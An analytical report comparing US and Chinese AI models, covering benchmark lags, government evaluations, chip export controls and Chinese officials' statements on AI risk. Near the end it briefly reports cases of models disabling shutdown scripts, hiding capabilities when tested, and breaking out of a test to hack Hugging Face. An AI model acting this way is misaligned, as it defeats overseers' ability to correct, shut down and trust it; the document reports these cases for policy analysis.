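Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's tests in October and ranked fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). K3 had scored 57 on an earlier version of the tests but scores 44 on the new one, so K3.1 Pro's 55 is an improvement. The ranking predates the newest American models.

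K3.1 Pro's total also combines very different results across subjects. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at automating business software, by 73% to 70%. In Moonshot's own comparison on scientific computing tasks, it scored 38%, against 63% for Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra.

Other analysts express the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to about 3% by October, after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Stanford's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7% in March.

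These percentages are a poor measure of how many months Chinese models trail by. If two models both score above 95% on an easy test, their scores will be less than five points apart even if one model is far better at harder work. In April, a month after Stanford's figure, American government testers found that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind.

### Government evaluations and private tests

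The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then used a method from school testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it has an even chance when θ equals δ. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results.

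On the resulting scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was about two months.

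In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI placed it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Available to developers? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (PUMaC) | Yes | 96 | 96 | 96 |
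| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91 | 90 | 96 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75 | 74 | 81 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Yes | 39 | 32 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 42 | 44 | 78 |

Chinese models may be weaker at long, difficult tasks in general, whether or not their developers have seen the questions. They trail American models by a wide margin on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, whose questions no developer can have trained a model on. That result alone would suggest that public benchmarks overstate how capable Chinese models are, but the gap is just as large on the hacking puzzles, which are public.

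Private tests do not always expose a hidden weakness in Chinese models, at least not in the newest ones. In one such test, by Artificial Analysis, models produce spreadsheets and other office documents from thousands of files that nobody outside the company has seen. Kimi K3 came second with 1,543 points, just behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The Chinese model took nearly an hour per task.

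CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists no evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the strongest Chinese model hasn't yet been through the most careful American tests.

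### Cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reached similar conclusions about hacking skills. It ran 70 narrow cybersecurity tests and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched American models released four to seven months before them (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI warned that the narrower gap can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

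Kimi K3 had not matched the best American models at cyberattacks by July. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

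Three months later, Moonshot had closed part of the gap. Its K3.1 Pro scored 95% on another cybersecurity benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis, compared with 58% for K3, according to Franzen.

### The gap since DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It was cheaper to run than similar American models, and share prices fell around the world. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it.

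Epoch AI's scores support the second half of that statement, at least for early 2025. R1 scored about three points below o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The frontier score takes about three months to rise by that much. The gap had widened by November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro and the best Chinese models were almost nine points, or more than seven months, behind it. CAISI's first tests of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, also found that they trailed American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

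| Chinese model | Date | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI points, converted at 14 a year |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | November 2025 | 7 to 8 months | Epoch AI points, converted at 14 a year |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Benchmark scores |

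The last figure comes from a different method and may not be comparable with CAISI's. But CAISI's two results, AISI's tests and Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages all suggest that the gap narrowed during 2026, though it probably stayed at least as wide as it was just after R1. Each Chinese release closes the gap for a few weeks, until new American models reopen it.

The gap may already have stopped narrowing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind American ones.

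### Models that laboratories hold back

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes finish a model months before they release it, and they use it themselves in the meantime. The real lag is the public lag plus the time the American company holds back its model, minus the time the Chinese company holds back its own. For example, if the public lag is five months, the American delay is four months and the Chinese delay is one, the real lag would be eight months.

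Government orders can also make the gap look smaller by removing leading American models from the comparison. Washington withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models about a month before Kimi K3 appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* compares GLM-5.2, which came out between those two events, with Claude Opus 4.8, which led it by five points on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5 scored 60 on that index in July. If the scale was the same in June and July, including Fable 5 would have made the June gap nine points.

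The size of *A* is hard to estimate from outside, and Chinese companies may hold models back too. The correction also matters less for some purposes. A held-back model can speed up its maker's own research, so it counts towards the American lead in a race to more powerful AI, but Chinese developers can't copy it until it is released.

The gap between released models can mislead anyone judging the effects of a slowdown. If American companies stopped training but kept releasing models they had already finished, that gap might grow for several months while China was catching up to the best models American companies had built.

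### Chinese research and shared methods

Specialists have been puzzled that American companies, which have far more computing power than Chinese ones, have not pulled further ahead. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a researcher admits to wondering about Chinese laboratories, "how do they keep doing this?"

Chinese labs' own research partly explains the size of the gap. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 on two of its own designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, according to its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Attention is how a model works out which earlier parts of a text matter for the next word, and it takes a lot of computation when texts are long.

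Chinese laboratories also learn from one another. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Z.ai's GLM-5 saves computation by using a form of attention that DeepSeek invented, in which the model processes only the most relevant parts of a long text. Such borrowing would continue during an American pause, so it should not count towards the share of Chinese progress that depends on American advances.

Some of the largest recent gains came from post-training, in which developers take a model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further on particular skills. K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of K3, gained 11 index points in three months. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Chinese developers can evidently make fast progress without training a new model from scratch. A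 stronger model's outputs are most useful during post-training, so these gains could come from good research, distillation or both.

### The dispute over distillation

The US government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", ABC News reports. Anthropic published some of the evidence in February 2026. It had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed the exchanges to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (about 150,000). The Chinese government denies the accusations.

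Anthropic's figures are evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale. Outsiders can't verify who did it, and Anthropic competes with the companies it named. The figures don't measure how much the answers improved anyone's models. In June, the best models from MiniMax and DeepSeek tied on the Artificial Analysis index, although Anthropic had attributed almost 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek. The tie is no evidence that more copying produces a better model, though DeepSeek may have chosen its questions better or copied other companies' models.

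Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign that Chinese developers rely on distilling American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic let only registered organisations use their models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so Chinese developers would have few examples to copy. If Chinese models are weakest where American outputs are hardest to get, they probably rely on those outputs elsewhere. However, writing attacks is also among the hardest tasks in model testing, and a developer with fewer chips might lag there without having copied anything.

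The crackdown on distillation could be a better test of how much Chinese models have relied on copying American ones. If they fall further behind as American companies block more accounts, copying was probably important. But Washington is also tightening its chip controls, which could widen the gap.

### From a lag to a forecast

These lags all measure China's distance from a leader that is still moving, so they don't show how long China would take to catch up if the United States paused. The narrowing during 2026 doesn't show this either, because the effect of a pause would depend on how Chinese developers gained ground. If they did so by copying more effectively, a pause would remove part of what sped them up, and the recent trend would overstate the risk of their overtaking the United States. If they did so through their own research, they would keep most of their speed and could pass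 the United States soon after the pause had lasted as long as the lag.

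## The chip gap and what it would let China do

During a long American pause, Chinese developers would have to rely more and more on their own research, which requires chips. The United States has several times as much AI compute as China, partly because it restricts sales of the best American chips to Chinese companies.

Analysts compare chips using H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that calculates twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit doesn't account for software, so it probably overstates what Chinese chips achieve in practice.

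### Shares of the world's AI compute

About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on known chip clusters, put the American share at about three-quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11%, measured by the electricity its chips draw, and assumes 15% by 2031. The United States therefore has roughly five to seven times as much AI compute as China.

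These figures probably understate what Chinese developers can use. The 11% comes from chip ownership data that exclude smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains. Customs records show where a chip went but not who uses it, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts as Malaysian.

### What China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips. Ascend chips are also much slower than Nvidia's, so Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most optimistic end of the estimate.

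Epoch AI based this estimate on the supply of memory, the part Huawei finds hardest to get. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
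| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, it could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI based that forecast on analysts' estimates of how many wafers Chinese memory makers will devote to HBM. It allowed for faulty ones and calculated how many of Huawei's Ascend chips the rest could supply.

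The quality of Huawei's Ascend processors also limits China. SMIC, which manufactures them, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits because export controls block their sale to China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting thousands of weaker chips into one system, but its software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

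Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case in which China greatly expands its memory production. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI compute there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations:

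- Court cases and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI discounted this for allegations that might be wrong, then scaled it up on the assumption that outsiders detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave 530,000.
- Reporters have counted dealers in China and learned how many chips some of them sell. Multiplying the number of dealers by their likely sales, and allowing for buyers who bypass them, gave 700,000.

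*No Red Flags*, an analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis that extends into 2026, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so this would be over a million H100s, or more computing power if many of the chips are newer. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it goes first. Ordinary servers fall into the same customs category, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contain AI chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also rests on private data that outsiders can't check.

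Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips legally. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, found that large data centres in Malaysia had become an important source of compute for China's leading AI companies. American officials began mapping these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

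### How the export controls developed

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them, which limited both what China could buy and what it could make. BIS expanded the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment, which is why Huawei depends on stockpiled HBM.

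The rules apply only above set levels of performance, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. China bought almost $18 billion worth, equal to about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it reversed the decision. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. During the ban, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch AI.

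In January 2026 the administration made it possible to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The rule limits shipments of any one product to China and Macau to half of what American customers have received. Exporters must also show that American buyers won't face shortages, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

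Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That would also be more than all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

The US government then turned to chips outside China. In May 2026 it clarified that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023, as Quartz (2026) reported. A Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips.

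Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with computing power above 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals only about 760 H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, unless the recipient is an American company, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

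The rule had an almost immediate effect. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues.

### Why China has ordered few H200s

Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, despite their shortage of compute. The Chinese government may have limited their orders to protect demand for domestic chips. It had restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume, and IFP, an American think tank, expected China to keep creating artificial demand for Huawei this way.

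Chinese companies may also have had better options. Nvidia's B200, the most sought-after chip on the black market in 2025, is more than twice as fast as an H200. Companies could also rent advanced chips abroad without dealing with Chinese customs. The American conditions may have deterred some buyers too.

If Beijing is holding orders back, it could change its mind during an American pause and purchases could rise quickly. If rented chips were the main substitute, orders should rise now that Washington has restricted rentals. Neither explanation implies that China has enough chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the impact of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge".

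### How long China would need to match American compute

Suppose American developers stopped increasing their training compute while Chinese developers kept adding chips. If the Americans have *R* times as much compute and Chinese compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, China catches up after ln *R* / ln *g* years. Better methods shorten this time by reducing the compute needed for the same results. If they reduce it by a factor of *m* each year, China matches the American results after ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *m*) years.

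The table uses three ratios of American to Chinese computing power. Parrack estimates a ratio of 3.5 between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart, and the national shares of 72% and 10% give 7.2. A study that Anthropic cites estimates 11 if the United States tightens its controls. For Chinese growth, the table uses a factor of 1.5 because Huawei's 2026 output alone would expand China's existing stock by roughly that much. The factor of 2.5 is the annual growth in worldwide quarterly sales of AI computing power since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The last two columns assume that better methods cut the compute needed each year to a third of the previous year's level.

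| American advantage | Compute grows 1.5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | 1.5× growth, better methods | 2.5× growth, better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 37 months | 16 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 7.2 to 1 | 58 months | 26 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 11 to 1 | 71 months | 31 months | 19 months | 14 months |

Chip controls delay China much less when methods improve quickly. With an American chip advantage of 7.2 to 1, holding China's yearly chip growth to a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.5 delays it by 32 months if methods don't improve, but by only four months if they improve threefold a year. With sixfold improvement and the slower chip growth, China would close the gap in 11 months. Chinese developers learn some of their methods from American research, so an American pause could slow that improvement. If a pause cut it from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the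 time China needs at the slower chip growth would rise from 16 months to 29.

Even these figures may overstate how long a single training run would take. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. China already has enough computing power for a run of that size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so Horinger could on paper finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. If its chips ran half as efficiently, it would need 72 days.

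The final training run therefore does not hold Chinese developers back, at least for models of that size, but they also need compute for the experiments before it and for serving customers afterwards. Kaplan still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The table is a better guide to when China could match American research capacity than to when it could train one large model.

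Kaplan's account also complicates Anthropic's case for chip controls. Anthropic wrote in May that most gains in AI capability had historically come from using more compute, but Kaplan says better algorithms have been the main source of gains in recent years. Anthropic argues in *2028* that developers need compute to discover better algorithms, so an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in methods. If so, controls slow both kinds of progress, but they don't stop Chinese developers from using methods that others have already found.

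### Whether controls lengthen or shorten the time available

Anthropic argues that a large lead makes caution easier, because when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks China would be more likely to engage productively on safety if the United States were well ahead. On this view, chip controls give the United States time to slow down without being overtaken.

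The opposing argument is that controls drive China to build a chip industry that the United States can't restrict, so using them shortens the time they will remain effective. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes how the controls, together with Chinese orders to use local chips, pushed Huawei towards large systems that make up for weak individual chips. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* argues that Western observers misjudge China by comparing single chips instead of whole systems. Epoch AI suggests the process could reinforce itself, because Chinese laboratories that can't get Nvidia chips run more of their work on Ascends and find the faults, and Huawei can use what they learn to improve its software.

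Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest in this dispute, replies that China was spending heavily on chips for years before the controls began, and that there is little evidence the controls have brought it close to catching up. IFP adds that American sales would hardly reduce Huawei's market, because Beijing protects that market anyway.

The production figures mostly support Anthropic's position for the next few years. If memory limits how many Ascends Huawei can make, extra customers can't raise its output much until Chinese factories make more memory. The controls on equipment are more likely to speed up self-reliance, because they force Chinese chipmakers to develop their own machines, but that effect would come late. A commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expected China to remain well behind in compute through 2027 but saw a serious chance that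 it would overtake the United States after 2030 if it mastered the most advanced circuit-printing technology.

How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If it were a pause of one or two years before 2030, the chip controls would give the United States extra time, and any boost to Chinese self-reliance would come too late to cancel it. If it lasted into the 2030s, the United States could not safely assume that China would still lack chips.

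### What would happen to unsold American chips

A slowdown could change where chips go, because Nvidia would look for other buyers if American companies needed fewer. A 5% fall in demand for its 2026 output would free about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make that year.

A pause limited to training new models would probably leave few chips unsold at first. The American think tank CNAS (2026) found that manufacturers could not keep up with demand for AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most AI compute probably doesn't belong to the frontier laboratories. Companies that stopped training could use their chips to serve customers, and others would buy whatever was left. A cap on the total compute that American companies may own, however, would force chips above the cap to go elsewhere.

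The H200 rules limit exports to China according to how many of the chips American customers have received, so the limit would stop rising if a slowdown led those customers to stop buying. But exporters would find it easier to show that American buyers weren't facing shortages. Nvidia would also have a stronger reason to lobby for looser rules, and lower prices would make smuggling cheaper.

Surplus chips could help Chinese developers even without leaving the United States. The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, but Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. If the American government capped its own companies' compute, it would also have to close this route to prevent Chinese developers from training models on the chips American developers had given up.

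## What Chinese officials have said about AI risk and slowing down

China's shortage of chips limits what its developers could do during an American slowdown, but the most direct evidence of what its leaders would choose to do is their own statements. Since 2023, Chinese officials have warned increasingly strongly that people could lose control of AI. They have said much less about the speed of development, and in their main published statements they neither promise nor refuse to match an American slowdown.

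### Which statements carry the most authority

President Xi Jinping's speeches carry the most weight, partly because other party and government bodies repeat them. In July 2026 he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The same list appeared almost word for word in an official safety framework in September and in a Communist Party journal in November. His speeches are therefore a good guide to the aims and wording of later documents. However, the July speech set no limits or deadlines for developers, so it gave little indication of what any particular rule would require.

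Party journals come next, especially *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Its articles help show which ideas the leadership finds acceptable, and so which policies it might adopt later. But an article may reflect only its author's opinion, and commentaries published only on the journal's website probably count for less than those in the printed issue.

Ministries speak for the government, mostly in stock phrases. When a reporter asked about Chinese ambitions in AI on July 16, 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian replied that AI development "bears on the well-being of all humanity" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). Another spokesman used the same sentence two months later in answer to a different question. Such phrases show the current diplomatic position, and a change in them can be an early sign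 that the position is changing.

State media are harder to interpret. Their commentaries sometimes convey official demands, but the government can disown what they publish. According to a July 17 record from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, when a reporter asked about an offensive video from the state newspaper China Daily, a spokesman replied that it was "not an act of the government". A state media commentary is therefore better evidence of what Beijing might ask for than of what it would accept.

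Scholars can say more than officials, and some advise the government. One of these advisers is Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, interviewed him in July about the risks of AI, and Pekingnology (2026) published the interview in English. The interview suggests that Chinese leaders tolerate public discussion of these risks, but it is not evidence that they will adopt his proposals.

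### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's Shanghai speech

Since October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's official position has been that AI should remain under human control and that countries should not use technological monopolies or coercive measures to hold others back. An action plan in July 2025 described AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), which would imply that a country restricting access to it is depriving everyone else.

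At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping said that "with AI advancing at a staggering speed", governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the full text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he also urges countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Chinese writers often make that complaint about American export controls, so Beijing could raise it against a slowdown that left those controls in place.

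In the speech, Xi told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity" and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Nothing he said suggests that development should slow. His numerical promises were about spreading the technology, and included 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

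The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, sees the speech as encouraging. In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI argues that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" since at least 2017. The speech supports this for talks and common rules. But calling for AI to stay under human control doesn't necessarily mean supporting a slowdown, since a Chinese official who wants better emergency procedures could say the same.

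### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national standards committee TC260. The committee wrote the third version with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It released this version on September 14, 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported.

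The warnings about loss of control have become less hypothetical with each version. The Straits Times (2026) reported the wording of the first two versions in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

| Version | Warning about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control |
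| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI might do these things after a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | AI already shows a tendency to improve itself at an accelerating pace, which might take its speed and direction beyond human prediction and control |

Version 2.0 also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. In a commentary on the regulator's website, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" and wrote that one aim was to protect the long-term survival of humanity. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about loss of control, along with concern about the abuse of open-source models.

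The new warning in version 3.0 is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) translates the key phrase as a "self-accelerating trend". This is the process that Amodei and other American advocates of a slowdown fear most.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) supports the warning with recent cases. Some models disabled scripts meant to shut them down, and others detected that they were being tested and hid their capabilities. One kind of case closely resembles OpenAI's accident in July, when models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, though the committee named neither company.

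But TC260 calls promoting AI innovation its "first priority". It wants regulators to be tolerant of research and to allow developers to make mistakes in supervised trials. None of its five principles deals with the pace of development. The closest is a promise to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks, which could in theory include limits on speed.

The framework also lists American-style export controls as a safety risk. The committee doesn't name the United States, but writes that "individual countries" use such controls to obstruct development and cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials treat chip controls and loss of control over AI as separate subjects, but the framework lists both as risks, so Chinese negotiators already have a reason to bring chips into any discussion of safety.

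The framework is guidance and not law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state broadcaster CCTV News that regulators could still use it as a standard for judging companies (*人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

### The *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay that went further than the framework had. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

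The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, is slightly ambiguous. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which need not involve runaway self-improvement. The reference to human survival is clear, and it was probably not a slip, because the journal's website repeated the whole passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to other problems, such as forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and the concentration of AI in a few rich countries, which hold 87% of large models, according to World Bank figures. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for repeated rounds of export controls, arguing that the controls have reduced trust between the great powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

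Qing Yuan agrees with American advocates of a slowdown that AI is advancing faster than governments can regulate it. Amodei would respond by slowing AI down, but Qing Yuan would speed up regulation, with better tools for finding flaws, tracing forgeries and responding to emergencies, so that innovation and risk control advance together.

The essay also recommends starting international cooperation with non-sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Limits on frontier models are among the most sensitive subjects. If Beijing followed this sequence, it would reach these limits last, perhaps years after an American pause of the length Amodei has in mind.

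A July commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), had been more explicit. It discusses the Hugging Face attack and treats loss of control as a real danger. It argues that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop AI, but to improve governance along the way. It blames the accident on American neglect of safety, and criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation. It also asks the world's leading AI companies to conduct research "prudently", the closest any of these texts comes to asking for a slower pace.

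### Replies to American calls for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. On Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*). The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times.

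Guo was milder on Tuesday, when a reporter asked about the American appeals and how China assessed the risks. He said that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", it was all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also cited the new safety framework.

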